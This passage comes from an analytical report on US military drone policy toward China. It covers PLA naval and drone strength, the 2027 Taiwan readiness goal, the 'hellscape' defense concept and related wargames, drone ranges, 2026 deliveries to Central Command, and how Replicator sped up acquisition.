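| Ships and submarines (Pentagon counts, 2023) | Over 370 | 293 | China |
| Carriers' displacement (published specifications) | Over 200,000 tons | About 1.1 million tons | United States |
| Launch cells on surface ships (rough sum) | About 4,000 | About 8,000 | United States |

Cell counts measure how many missiles a ship can carry, whether or not the cells are loaded. This matters more than it did in 2023. Tucker (2026), in *Pentagon update on National Defense Strategy cites progress, omits key threats*, describes American arsenals as depleted and criticizes the Pentagon for masking this in a report to Congress. Ships also cannot easily reload cells at sea, so an American destroyer that has fired all its missiles has to sail to a port, which in the western Pacific may be within range of Chinese missiles.

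None of the three measures includes China's land-based missiles, which are probably the main threat to American ships near Taiwan. The measures also leave out where the ships are. The Congressional Research Service calls China's navy formidable in its near seas, and most of its fleet is there, whereas the US Navy has to cover the Atlantic and the Middle East too. Hicks was right that China has more ships, although the US fleet is heavier and better armed. In a war over Taiwan, China's advantage in numbers would matter more than the American lead in tonnage suggests.

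China also has a large lead in its ability to replace losses. The Pentagon describes it as the top commercial shipbuilder by most measures, with the capacity to build warships of every kind in large numbers. An Office of Naval Intelligence slide that circulated widely in 2023 put Chinese shipyard capacity at about 23 million tons a year and American capacity at under 100,000. Nearly all Chinese output is merchant ships, and yards that build tankers cannot quickly switch to destroyers, but the gap suggests that China would be better placed in a war that lasted years.

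### What is known about the PLA's drones

China's lead in ships does not show that it also leads in drones, and the evidence on drones is much thinner. Neither government appears to have published a total for the PLA's stock, and the public information mostly covers types of drone. T2COM (2025), the US Army command responsible for training and modernization, describes large aircraft such as the WZ-7 and TB-001 that could search for American and Taiwanese ships, armed drones of the Wing Loong family, and the CH-901, a one-way attack drone that a truck can launch. It expects the PLA to be able to absorb heavy drone losses in a war. The Star's *China’s military rapidly expands use of low-cost AI-powered drones in ‘phased leap’* (2025) relays a Chinese state television report on a drone that weighs less than a kilogram, can carry up to three grenades and is meant for infantry units throughout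 the PLA. The broadcaster did not say how many units had it.

The Pentagon's 2025 edition adds new models from the November 2024 Zhuhai air show, including one with a claimed range of 8,500 kilometers. Models shown there may be years from service or may never enter it. Chinese arms companies use the show to find customers and have sold armed drones to at least ten countries, including Pakistan, Egypt and Serbia.

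How autonomous these machines are is also uncertain. The Pentagon judged that the Chinese systems advertised as using AI to navigate and coordinate "generally still require human operators" to set fixed targets in advance, fly the drone remotely or provide a lot of other input. It called the AI features shown at Zhuhai either aspirational or modest. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) describes more recent claims. Engineers at the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group said on state television in 2026 that one person could control a swarm of 96 drones and that the drones could finish a mission together with no signal. A much smaller firm advertises a module that lets a quadcopter recognize targets by itself.

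Hosford thinks the swarm claim gains some credibility because civilian companies have said much the same. That seems generous, since they all have products to sell, and a filmed demonstration does not show how a swarm copes with jamming or enemy fire. More usefully, he notes that Chinese trade fairs show ordinary civilian drones alongside data links that reach 100 kilometers, which few civilians need, and radar-absorbing coatings, which almost none need. It is often hard to tell which products are military, so any estimate of PLA drones depends on which ones the analyst counts as military.

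### Factories, parts and yearly output

The strongest evidence of China's numerical strength in drones comes from industry. The Senate hearing witness's figure of more than 90 percent was for China's share of world sales of non-military small drones. China exported more than 2.4 million drones in the first half of 2026, about 25 percent more than a year earlier, according to ThePrint, which was summarizing Chinese commentary. This is roughly 12 times the number of attack drones that the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program aims to buy by 2027. But the export figure covers all kinds of drone, and a cheap camera drone has no warhead or fuze and usually has little protection against jamming. The exports reflect Chinese manufacturing capacity and foreign demand, and the PLA could presumably take over some of that capacity in a war.

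China's hold on parts may matter more than its hold on finished drones. DroneLife (2025) reports that much of the supply chain for drone components is overseas, particularly in China, and that the US Army wants Americans to make more of the motors, sensors, batteries and circuit boards. RUSI (2025), a London defense think tank, singled out the neodymium magnets in drone motors, which civilian industries also want in large quantities. It expected Ukraine's cheap drones to survive Chinese restrictions in the near term, but thought NATO countries would struggle to find substitutes when parts ran short. It also thought a British and Latvian plan to provide a million drones for Ukraine would be very hard to carry out without Chinese input. China leads in batteries too, and Hosford expects better batteries to give small drones more range or heavier payloads.

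Russia depends on the same suppliers. The Pentagon found that China had continued to export microelectronics and small turbojet engines that Russia uses in military drones. *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* (Gertz, November 2026) cites a congressional commission's finding that China supplies 90 percent of Russia's imports of sanctioned technology. Ukrainian and Russian output is therefore partly an indirect measure of Chinese output.

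Dan Driscoll, the Army secretary, is the most convenient source for yearly totals. He gave Reuters round numbers in November 2025 when he announced a plan to buy far more drones. The War Zone's *Army Sets Out To Buy A Million Drones By 2028* describes the plan, which could include anything from small quadcopters to long-range attack drones.

| Country | Drones a year | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
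| United States | About 50,000 | The Army's purchases |
| Ukraine | About 4 million | Estimated production |
| Russia | About 4 million | Estimated production |
| China | More than 8 million | Estimated capacity |

The rows measure different things. The American figure covers one service's purchases and excludes those of the other services and private customers. Driscoll was guessing at what China could make, and he was seeking funding. The Ukrainian and Russian totals are mostly small quadcopters that fly a few miles and cost hundreds of dollars, so a sum that combines them with long-range drones is of little use to a planner in the Pacific. Hicks and Sherman wrote of tens of thousands of cheap drones a month in those countries, while Driscoll's figure works out at more than 300,000. Hicks and Sherman may have meant larger types, but they do not say so.

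Even allowing for a wide margin of error, the United States was far behind all three. This supports Hegseth's claim about adversaries' millions of cheap drones. But if Driscoll's estimate is roughly right, Russia alone made enough drones for the claim to be true, regardless of how many the PLA bought.

### The order for a million drones

Since 2025, many articles on Chinese drones have said that Beijing ordered almost a million one-way attack drones for delivery by 2026. The earliest account appears to be Defence Blog's *China places massive order for kamikaze drones*, which is based on a conversation with an unnamed representative of Poly Technologies, a Chinese state-owned arms company. The representative said the company had an order for "almost a million drones for our government" and was turning other clients away.

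Defence Blog uses the word "kamikaze" in its article, but the word is not in the quotation, and the outlet adds that the type and specifications are undisclosed. It published no contract and found no second source, and Beijing had not confirmed the order. The representative also had a reason to exaggerate, because telling foreign customers that a factory is full makes its product sound popular and may prepare them for a higher price.

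Later writers dropped most of these caveats. By October 2025, DroneXL (2025) was citing the order in an article on a Bloomberg editorial about Chinese attack drones, still with the word "reportedly". StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2026), published the following May, described the million as long-range drones based on Iran's Shahed, which China was "obtaining or making" to bombard Guam and other bases for at least ten weeks. That article does not attribute its figure to Poly Technologies, so the number may have a separate origin, but nothing in the first report supports that version.

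The meaning of the claim depends on the type of drone. A million small quadcopters at $500 each would cost $500 million, which China could easily afford, but they could not fly from the mainland to Taiwan, let alone Guam. A million Shahed-type drones at $20,000 each, a low estimate, would cost $20 billion, or nearly 9 percent of the defense budget China announced for 2024.

A PLA order for a million small drones is plausible, since the US Army plans to buy that many and Chinese industry could probably make them in a few months. But the only evidence for the order is one anonymous remark, so estimates of the PLA's stock should not include it. Even a genuine order would not show how many drones have arrived or how many soldiers can fly them.

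### What happens in 2027

Hicks mentioned 2027 as one of Beijing's dates, and many people in Washington treat it as the year when China may attack Taiwan. The date began as a modernization goal that China's top military body, the Central Military Commission, set internally in late 2019 and Beijing made public in October 2020. The public wording is about speeding up the "integrated development" of mechanization, information technology and AI in the armed forces, and it does not mention Taiwan.

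In the 2022 report the Pentagon made the connection to Taiwan carefully. If China met the goal, the PLA *could* become a more credible military tool for the Communist Party to use as it pursued unification. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was openly doubtful that autumn. China would be playing "a very, very dangerous game" if it tried to invade, he said, because its forces had neither the experience nor the training, as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Does China Have the Military Wherewithal to Match its Ambitions?*

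In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who led US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told senators that the threat to Taiwan could materialize within six years, and commentators soon treated this as a deadline. In February 2023 CIA director William Burns made the best-known statement about the intelligence, saying the United States knew that Xi Jinping had instructed the PLA to be ready by 2027 to invade Taiwan successfully. He added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade in 2027 or any other year.

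Burns's second sentence gets much less attention than his first. An order to be ready by a certain date is evidence of the capability Xi wants. It doesn't show that the PLA will achieve it, and it shows even less about whether he would then go to war.

The December 2025 edition is bolder in its summary than in its main text. The summary states that Beijing expects to be able, by the end of 2027, to win a war over Taiwan. This statement, introduced with "in other words", paraphrases three Chinese phrases: "strategic decisive victory", "strategic counterbalance" and "strategic deterrence and control". Ten pages into the main text, the edition warns that China hides information about these goals and has not published significant requirements for them.

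Outside the summary, American analysts qualify their explanations of the Chinese slogans with "likely" and "probably". Decisive victory likely means that the PLA could credibly win a war at an acceptable cost, probably a war over Taiwan in which the United States takes part. Counterbalance likely means having enough nuclear and other deterrent forces to hold the Americans back. The third phrase likely refers to keeping other countries from joining in or taking advantage. These interpretations are reasonable, but someone who read only the summary would take them for Beijing's own statements.

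The same edition has a good deal of evidence that the PLA may be less ready than its leaders want. It has not fought a war in decades, and has never fought with its current equipment or command structure. Corruption investigations had removed one defense minister by the end of 2023 and reached two more members of the Central Military Commission by early 2025. But the Chinese navy kept five to nine ships around Taiwan on about 75 percent of days in 2024, up from 27 percent in 2022, which shows that China can sustain the pressure and is getting a lot of practice. A blockade or an invasion would need many more ships, and they would have to operate under fire.

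The newest assessment is the *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published in November 2026 by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and is not an intelligence agency. Gertz reports that the commission found the PLA had made steady progress toward a 2027 readiness milestone for an invasion despite large purges, and that the purges had left Xi with more personal control over decisions about war than any leader since Mao.

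The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News' *美國會報告：中國結合多重手段 加大對台施壓* (2026) reports that the commission also thinks Beijing hopes to get what it wants without a full invasion, and is developing the ability to blockade or quarantine the island. Japan's Jiji Press' *中国、対日圧力を多角化* adds that the commission expects the next 24 months to shape relations across the strait for years, because China will use Taiwan's local elections in 2026 and presidential election in 2028 to judge whether it can still steer the island toward unification. If Beijing decides it cannot, the commission expects more coercion, such as restrictions on shipping or a blockade. On this view, Taiwan's 2028 vote may matter at least as much as whether the PLA meets its 2027 goal.

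## Whether cheap drones offset Chinese numbers

Neither Hicks in her speeches nor Hegseth in his memo explained in any detail how cheap drones would stop Chinese ships. Think tanks and American commanders in the Pacific have given fuller accounts. Some researchers have also tried out the idea in wargames, in which teams of experts play the two sides under agreed rules.

### The "hellscape" plan

In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, told the Washington Post that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait "into an unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. He would use classified capabilities to make Chinese forces "utterly miserable for a month", which would buy him time for everything else, according to the Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026). Paparo expected drones to delay an invasion until American ships, aircraft and submarines could arrive, but he did not claim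 that they would defeat it. His command had first used the word "hellscape" in August 2023, the month Hicks announced Replicator, according to Easton's *Crossing a Hellscape* (2026), a study for the US Naval War College.

The plan depends on how hard it is to land an army from the sea. Large Chinese ships would have to cross about 170 km of water, stop offshore, move troops into landing craft and helicopters, and go back for more. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026), in *Hellscape for Taiwan*, cite an estimate that the Chinese navy can land about 19,000 troops in one trip, while the Allies landed about 156,000 in Normandy on the first day. China would therefore need many crossings, and an amphibious ship that drones disable on the first crossing would miss the rest.

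Some drones would find the fleet for missiles launched from farther away, while others would carry warheads. A warhead of 50 to 100 kg is unlikely to sink a large ship, but it could wreck the radars and radios and put the ship out of action until it is repaired. Even a drone that hits nothing helps if the ship fires an expensive missile at it. Suppose that Taiwan launches 100 drones and 50 cruise missiles, and the Chinese fire one interceptor at each. They would use 150 interceptors, while two Type 052D destroyers, with 64 launch cells each, could hold only 128 at one per cell. Ships cannot easily reload at sea, so the next wave would meet weaker defenses. But a captain who can tell a slow drone from a fast missile would use guns or jammers on the drone and save the interceptors.

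Pettyjohn and Campbell, who work at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), give the most detailed public version of the idea. They divide the waters off Taiwan into four layers:

- From 80 to 40 km offshore, long-range attack drones, explosive drone boats, underwater drones and a few cruise missiles attack the fleet as it gathers.
- From 40 to 5 km, sea mines slow the landing craft and force them into narrow lanes, where salvos of 15 to 20 attack drones hit them from several directions. Large multirotor drones replace the mines as the Chinese clear them.
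- In the last 5 km, which landing craft would cross in about 10 minutes in waves of about 20, soldiers on shore use small drones, rockets and short-range missiles against targets they can see.
- On the beach, mines block the exits while small drones attack the troops and unloading ships.

Only the first layer resembles what Paparo seemed to have in mind for American forces. The other three need people and weapons on Taiwan itself, so Pettyjohn and Campbell think the hellscape makes more sense as a Taiwanese plan than an American one.

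### Wargames and calculations

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published the best-known war games on an invasion of Taiwan in January 2023. Its researchers set the war in 2026 and ran the game 24 times, three with the assumptions they thought most likely and 21 with variations, according to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*. In most scenarios the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the landing but lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members, according to CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War*.

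Cheap drones had little to do with that outcome. The American teams relied mainly on submarines, and on bombers and fighters that launched missiles from a distance. Three weeks of fighting used up all or nearly all of the American long-range missiles, including more than 4,000 air-launched JASSMs and about 200 LRASMs, the version built to hit ships, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Expends Most Long-Range Standoff Munitions in Weeks in CSIS Wargames*. That shortage is the best argument for cheap drones in the CSIS results, though it is indirect. The defenders would still have to stop Chinese ships in the fourth week, and drones that factories can make by the thousand might do it.

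Drones mattered more in the Air Force's own games, some of them run with outside organizations such as the RAND Corporation. Swarms of fairly cheap, networked and highly autonomous drones were a decisive factor in the defense of Taiwan, according to The War Zone's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames*. A 2020 RAND report described their main job as finding the invasion fleet and guiding American anti-ship missiles to it. In that role, drones make the expensive missiles more effective but do not replace them. The result also depends on whether the drones can communicate with one another while China jams them. Because the games are largely classified, outsiders cannot check what the players assumed about that.

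CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) combines a dataset of military drone transfers from 1995 to 2023, case studies of the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and a tabletop exercise on using drones over Taiwan. The organizers designed the exercise to generate new ideas, so it cannot show how often drones would have changed the result. The report's main finding was that if China had invaded at the time, its forces would have been better placed to use drones than American or Taiwanese forces, partly because they already had many types of cheap drones and partly because they would have been fighting close to home.

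They wanted the Pentagon to buy more long-range drones that were "good enough", a smaller number of stealthy ones to scout in heavily defended airspace, and simple autonomous attack drones that could overwhelm the defenses of Chinese ships. They concluded that drones would not win the war by themselves. In the recent wars they studied, drones did the most damage when used to find targets for artillery or other weapons.

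Larger drones did well in a later wargame by the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, which compared two possible versions of the US Air Force in a war over Taiwan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight* reports that the players unanimously preferred the version with fewer fighters but more bombers, radar planes and Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Because that version had more of all three, the vote is weak evidence of how much the drones alone contributed. These drones also cost millions of dollars each, far more than the disposable ones in Hegseth's memo.

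Pettyjohn and Campbell offer one of the few public estimates of how much damage cheap drones could do to a fleet. They calculate that 100 attack drones similar to the Shahed, fired together with 50 Harpoon cruise missiles, would damage about 10 ships, while the drones alone would hit only two or three. They attribute the rest to the combination, since the first wave would leave the defenders badly placed to meet a different kind of threat. They give no figure for 50 Harpoons fired alone, so the estimate does not show how much the drones add to the missiles' effect.

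China has more than 140 major surface warships. At two or three hits for every 100 drones, hitting each ship once would take about 4,700 to 7,000 drones, if no ship was hit twice. At $20,000 each, a low price for a Shahed type, the drones would cost $94 million to $140 million, less than a single new frigate. On paper, Replicator's "multiple thousands" is about the right number. The estimate assumes the drones are already within range and leaves out the civilian ships China would add to the fleet.

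### How far the drones can fly

Range matters more around Taiwan than in Ukraine, where a soldier can launch a drone from a trench a few kilometers from the enemy. A small quadcopter with a range of 10 to 20 km, launched from a Taiwanese beach, covers only the last 6 to 12 percent of the strait. It could reach landing craft on their way in, but most of the large ships would stop farther out.

Apart from Taiwan, the nearest large territory from which American forces might fight is Luzon, the main northern island of the Philippines. Its north coast is about 360 km from the southern tip of Taiwan and about 640 km from the middle of the Taiwan Strait. Guam, the closest large American base on US soil, is about 2,900 km from the middle of the strait. The table compares those distances with the approximate published ranges of three weapons, and with the 300 km that Pettyjohn and Campbell set as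 a minimum for drones launched from Taiwan. LUCAS is an American one-way attack drone modeled on the Shahed.

| Weapon | Range | From Taiwan's west coast | From northern Luzon | From Guam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small quadcopter | 10–20 km | The final approach to the beach | Out of range | Out of range |
| Switchblade 600 | About 40 km | The area where ships would launch landing craft | Out of range | Out of range |
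| Drone with the 300 km minimum | 300 km | The whole strait | Out of range | Out of range |
| LUCAS | About 800 km | The whole strait and ports beyond it | The strait, with about 160 km to spare | Out of range |

Even a LUCAS launched from Luzon would have trouble hitting a moving fleet. Cruising at about 140 km an hour, it would need roughly four and a half hours to reach the middle of the strait, and a fleet sailing at 15 knots covers about 125 km in that time. Operators would have to send the drone to where they expected the fleet to be, then either update it by radio or let it search for ships on its own.

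Moving the launch point closer solves part of the problem. The Philippine islands of Batanes are about 200 km from southern Taiwan, and Japan's westernmost island, Yonaguni, is about 110 km from the east coast. American forces would need permission from Manila or Tokyo to attack from there. In the CSIS games, most aircraft also start too far away to be of much use without Japanese bases. Drones could also be launched from ships. The US Navy first launched an attack drone from a warship in December 2025, according to CENTCOM (2026), the US command for the Middle East. But a ship within 800 km of the strait is well inside the range of China's anti-ship missiles.

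Of the systems the Pentagon has confirmed buying, LUCAS is therefore the one that American forces could most plausibly use in the strait, launching it from Luzon, Japan's southern islands or ships. The Switchblade 600s bought under Replicator and the small drones that Hegseth wants for every squad would matter mainly if they were on Taiwan when the war began, or with troops defending another island from a landing.

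CNAS recommended in 2024 that Washington consider storing short- and medium-range drones on Taiwan in peacetime, but warned of political risks, presumably because Beijing would treat it as a provocation. Waiting is militarily risky, because in the CSIS games the fighting around the island kept supplies out for weeks, so Taiwan would have had to fight with what it already had. Selling drones to Taiwan is less provocative. In 2024 the US government cleared the sale of 291 Altius 600M-V and 720 Switchblade 300 drones, as FlightGlobal reported, and an $11 billion package that the State Department proposed in December 2025 includes scouting drones. Taiwan's own factories can make only an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, against a government goal of 180,000 by 2028.

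### Objections and replies

The distance problem also weakens the claim that the drones would be cheap. A drone that flies 800 km needs more fuel, a bigger airframe and better navigation than one that flies 20 km, so the Pentagon gets fewer of them for the same money. A LUCAS, which the Pentagon has said costs roughly $35,000, is still far cheaper than a missile that costs more than $1 million. But the price gap overstates the drone's advantage, because the missile carries a much larger warhead and is far harder to shoot down.

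Weather good enough for a Chinese landing would probably be good enough for drones launched from Taiwan. The strait is rough for much of the year and strong winds ground small drones, but landing craft need calm seas too, so China would choose its day accordingly. Drones launched from Luzon, hundreds of kilometers away, may face quite different weather.

Jamming is harder to counter. China would try to block both satellite navigation and the radio links to operators, and most drones in Ukraine still depend on a pilot. For short distances, Ukrainian companies have a fairly cheap fix that keeps the drone flying at a target its operator has already marked.

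Farther out, Pettyjohn and Campbell would have the drones use their own sensors and attack any ship they meet, because Taiwan should not count on having live tracks of particular ships. The plan works against jamming largely because no person chooses which ship to attack. But militia boats and requisitioned civilian vessels would be sailing with the Chinese fleet, some of them carrying reflectors and false heat sources to draw fire. The drones would waste many warheads on these boats and might hit a vessel that had nothing to do with the invasion.

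Easton reports that Chinese specialists have also proposed lasers on ships, better intelligence and electronic warfare, and attacks on American supply lines. Lasers would directly counter the drones' main advantage, because each shot costs very little and a ship can keep firing as long as it has power. But a laser has to stay on one target for several seconds, and fog or sea spray weakens the beam, so a salvo from several directions could still get through. Attacking supply lines looks like the better option for China, because it could stop drones that have to come from the United States before they arrive.

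Chinese officials have been dismissive in public. A defense ministry spokesman said that Americans who promote the hellscape "should prepare to burn in hell", and the PLA's main media outlet predicted that Taiwan's defenders would be dead before American help arrived. Easton says, however, that many Chinese military experts take massed cheap drones seriously. He thinks the plan worries China's leaders, though they probably do not believe that the United States has made it work. The public statements are weak evidence either way, but the proposals for countering the drones suggest that some people in China expect to face them.

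China can also build drones, in far greater numbers than anyone else. CNA (2025), a research center that works for the US Navy, warns that American forces near Taiwan could meet Chinese swarms launched from land, ships and aircraft. Those drones would hunt for the launchers the hellscape depends on. Pettyjohn and Campbell answer that small launchers are hard to find, because a pickup truck with drones in the back looks like any other truck.

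A defender can also succeed without outproducing the attacker. Taiwan only has to stop the ships that carry troops, and China has relatively few of those and could not replace them in a war lasting weeks. This is probably the best reply to the objection about Chinese industry, but it gets weaker the longer the war lasts and the more civilian ferries China can press into service.

The plan also assumes an invasion. If China blockaded Taiwan instead, its ships could stay well away from the coast, beyond the reach of everything in the three inner layers. Many of the blockade scenarios that CSIS gamed turned into large convoy battles like those of the Second World War, according to *Report Launch*, its July 2025 event to present the results. Long-range drones might help to escort or attack a convoy, but quadcopters on the beach would not.

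Publicizing the plan may also encourage China to attack early. Demri Greggo, then a contributing fellow at Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors military restraint, asked why China would wait for the United States to finish its hellscape if it could take Taiwan by force in 2027. That risk exists only if Chinese leaders believe both that their own forces are ready and that the American plan will soon work. Easton's evidence suggests that they doubt the plan will soon work, which makes a hurried attack less likely but also makes the plan a weaker deterrent than Hicks hoped.

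The case for cheap underwater drones is stronger than these arguments about flying ones might suggest. CSIS's *The Next Offset* recommends them alongside nuclear submarines because the PLA is relatively weak under water. Pettyjohn and Campbell would have them wait near the fleet's route and attack ships whose sound or magnetic signature matches a programmed type. Jamming radio and satellite signals has little effect on a weapon that finds its target by sound. But these drones are slow, so they need a long head start, and there is less wartime experience with them than with drone boats.

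### Where the systems went in 2026

Although Hegseth's memo gave Indo-Pacific units priority, the largest delivery the Pentagon has described in any detail went to the Middle East, where the United States was at war with Iran. On 4 November 2026 the department announced that its portfolio manager for unmanned systems had delivered more than 25,000 systems to Central Command that year, for about $782 million. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026), which closely follows the official release, gives the breakdown.

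| Type | Number |
|---|---|
| Counter-drone systems | More than 24,000 |
| One-way attack drones | More than 1,300 |
| Uncrewed boats and underwater drones | More than 100 |

So about 19 in 20 of the systems were for stopping other people's drones. The 1,300 attack drones are a useful number, enough for about 13 of the raids in Pettyjohn and Campbell's calculation, but far fewer than the headline suggests.

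It is also unclear what counts as a "system". A defense official told Janes (2026), a defense publisher, that the United States had deployed more than 20 Merops systems against Iranian drones. Each Merops launches small interceptor drones, and Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told lawmakers that the Army had bought 13,000 of these interceptors within about eight days of the start of the war. The Pentagon probably counted every interceptor, because 24,000 complete sets of launchers and sensors would be implausibly many. If so, that one order could account for more than half of the total, and troops have probably already used up some of it.

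In May 2026 the counter-drone task force, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, awarded a $500 million contract to Perennial Autonomy, which makes Merops. According to ASDNews' *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 Awards $500M Counter-UAS Contract* (2026), the interceptors target automatically but leave the decision to use lethal force to a person. Pettyjohn and Campbell say the Merops interceptor, the Surveyor, costs about $15,000 and has shot down thousands of Shahed-type Russian drones. At that price, the Surveyor is a far better answer to a cheap drone than the $2 million missile that Hegseth complained about.

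Central Command had begun to use attack drones before the war. In December 2025 it set up Task Force Scorpion Strike, the first American squadron of one-way attack drones in the region, and equipped it with LUCAS. CENTCOM's *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025) tied the squadron to Hegseth's order four months earlier to speed up drone purchases. In August 2026, the sixth month of the war, the command announced a second unit, Task Force Falcon Strike, which is to use attack drones in the air, on the water and under it. It was still consulting regional partners and inviting them to join, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom creates multinational attack drone task force* (2026).

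Sending the drones to a war in progress made sense, and the fighting has presumably taught American crews a good deal about launching and supplying them in large numbers. But the war is a poor test of the hellscape, because much of the American effort went into defending bases and Iran does not have a navy like China's. The United States can also launch from allied territory close to its targets in the Middle East, which it may not be able to do near Taiwan.

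The interceptors may carry over to a war over Taiwan better than the attack drones. CNAS (2025), drawing partly on a US-China wargame, found American forces unprepared for drone attacks, which bases in Japan, Guam and the Philippines would face in such a war. An interceptor with a range of 20 km can protect an airfield on Okinawa as well as one in the Gulf, because the enemy's drones come to it. Defending bases with interceptors would reduce China's advantage in drones without the United States having to solve the problem of distance.

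The deliveries to Central Command do not prove that the Pacific went without. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*, the department invested more than $6 billion in unmanned systems over the year to November 2026, almost eight times the value of the Central Command package. In its November announcement, the department promised to keep supplying Central Command while rapidly expanding deliveries to the Pacific and Europe, but it gave no quantities or dates for either.

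## How Replicator shortened the path to delivery

In *DOD's Replicator Program*, his written testimony for the October hearing, Greenwalt (2023) estimated how long each step in acquiring a new weapon normally takes. The Pentagon's joint review of a requirement takes two to three years, the budget process about three more, and a full competition to choose a company almost two. The winner then spends 18 to 24 months building a production line. That adds up to roughly nine or ten years, while Hicks had promised thousands of systems in two years.

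Replicator mostly took drones that the services were already developing or buying and removed obstacles to their delivery, because no new design could have gone through the full acquisition process in time. Much of what outsiders know about the method comes from Hicks and Sherman, whose account gives specific dates and procedures that mostly agree with what DIU published at the time.

| Step | What Replicator did | Effect on the check | Public evidence |
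|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on the topic | Hicks announced it before most of the department knew | Partly skipped | Good |
| Requirement | Offices confirmed needs together, on secure calls | Ran in parallel | Good |
| Choice of systems | Services nominated, Hicks approved | Kept, with top priority | Good on procedure, poor on reasons |
| Money | Existing budget lines and shifted funds | Kept, in a shortened form | Partial |
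| Contracts | Existing contracts and DIU's faster competitions | Lighter rules, under existing law | Partial |
| Safety, legal review and testing | Unknown | Unknown | Almost none |

### Stating the need

Hicks signed a charter on the day of her speech. It set up a steering group, which she chaired with Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The group would work on one military problem at a time for 18 months. Each problem had to affect several services, work on it had to be moving too slowly, and commercial technology had to offer a way to speed it up.

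The department's senior leaders had agreed to that text, which left out the subject of the first effort and the name "Replicator". Hicks's team had sounded out allies in each service, but the service secretaries' offices got the finished speech only the evening before she gave it. Hicks and Sherman write that this was deliberate, because they had seen officials water down or delay other leaders' plans. Some people in the Pentagon complained. When the department prepared Replicator 2 a year later, Hicks let the committees vet several topics and telephoned each service secretary before the launch.

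Normally, offices confirm one after another that a command's request reflects a real need. Confirming the need and then choosing systems can take one to two years. Replicator's team had about three months, from the steering group's first meeting in late September 2023 to its next in December. Hicks explained in a 2024 speech that the offices instead "get on a secure call together and confirm it in real-time". She denied that this meant building a weapon before its design is finished, which she called "acquisition malpractice".

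By her description, every office still had to agree, so the check ran in parallel instead of being dropped. Its independence is less certain, because Grady, one of Replicator's two sponsors, also led the council that approves joint requirements as vice chairman. The demand was real, since Indo-Pacific Command had already told Hicks and Grady that it could use cheap autonomous systems and had put them at the top of a list for DIU to speed up. But Hicks announced drones before the offices had confirmed the detailed needs, so they could still influence which drones to buy but had little say in whether to buy them at all.

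### Choosing the systems

At the first meeting, some service leaders wanted more market research, and one wanted a definition of "attritable" that would not conflict with the service's other plans. Several combatant commands brought lists of systems they had already tried. The services then nominated candidates. While DIU matched these to the commands' needs, its staff looked at how many systems each factory could make, what each system would probably cost and which existing contracts the department could use.

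Hicks approved the first group, or tranche, of systems shortly before Christmas 2023, less than four months after her speech. During the review, she sent some nominations back for more work, and several of those joined the second tranche in the summer of 2024. The department has not published the review's scores or reasons.

Clark thought the analysis was weak. He told the House Armed Services Committee hearing that Australia's defense department had a much more robust way of comparing possible solutions, including ones that would create new problems for an enemy. Greenwalt worried that the services might nominate immature technology they wanted someone else to fund, or hold back drones that were ready, for fear of losing the money to another program. Nothing public shows whether either happened.

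After that, Replicator relied mainly on attention from senior leaders. The steering group met every quarter, a working group under DIU's director, Doug Beck, met about once a month, and Hicks received written updates every week. Hicks and Sherman describe a system in which many offices could each stop a program, but none could approve enough of it to guarantee success. Bringing those offices together under the deputy secretary made it harder for them to stall, and presumably also harder to object.

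### Moving money without a new program

A military service needs approval from Congress to start something new in the middle of a budget year. In July 2023 Senate appropriators refused to give the Pentagon blanket authority for such starts, saying that this authority "would undermine the constitutional authority of the Congress". They also said that they usually approved individual requests, and that the Pentagon was not making full use of its existing power to shift money.

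Hicks's team designed Replicator to fit that answer. The services would keep running their own drone programs, and Replicator would steer more money into selected ones. The team expected to need about $500 million in the first year and the same in fiscal 2025, and in March 2024 Hicks confirmed the total of about $1 billion. She had earlier put the cost at "about 0.5 percent of the Defense budget", but that would be more than $4 billion. The actual share was closer to 0.06 percent a year.

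Congress passed the fiscal 2024 defense budget in March 2024, almost six months late. In the meantime, the Pentagon asked to shift fiscal 2023 money from accounts that were underspending, a request that four committees would normally review. Instead, the appropriators canceled the funding the Pentagon had offered and put it into the 2024 act, in which they announced "more than $200,000,000" for Replicator. This was quicker, but it probably gave the two armed services committees less chance to examine the request.

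The $300 million request and the $200 million appropriation, which the Congressional Research Service lists separately, may therefore overlap. The published appropriation is also lower than the real one. According to Hicks and Sherman, the department and Congress agreed to acknowledge only the smaller figure because naming the budget lines would have revealed what kinds of drone the Pentagon was buying. If the two years were roughly equal, as Hicks said, the true first-year figure was about $500 million.

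The second year went worse. Congress funded the department through a stopgap for all of fiscal 2025 instead of passing a regular defense budget. The reconciliation act that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, less than eight weeks before Replicator's deadline, provided a separate $500 million for attritable autonomous systems. Hicks and Sherman believe this replaced the missing money. That fits a remark by Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, that Replicator had spent $500 million by April 2025.

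The $1 billion is not Replicator's full cost, because Hicks told services and commands to pay for any drones they nominated for the second tranche, while the central budget covered the shared software. They still nominated drones. Paying gave them a stake in the result, but it also made it harder to tell which drones the services would have bought without Replicator.

### Contracts and companies

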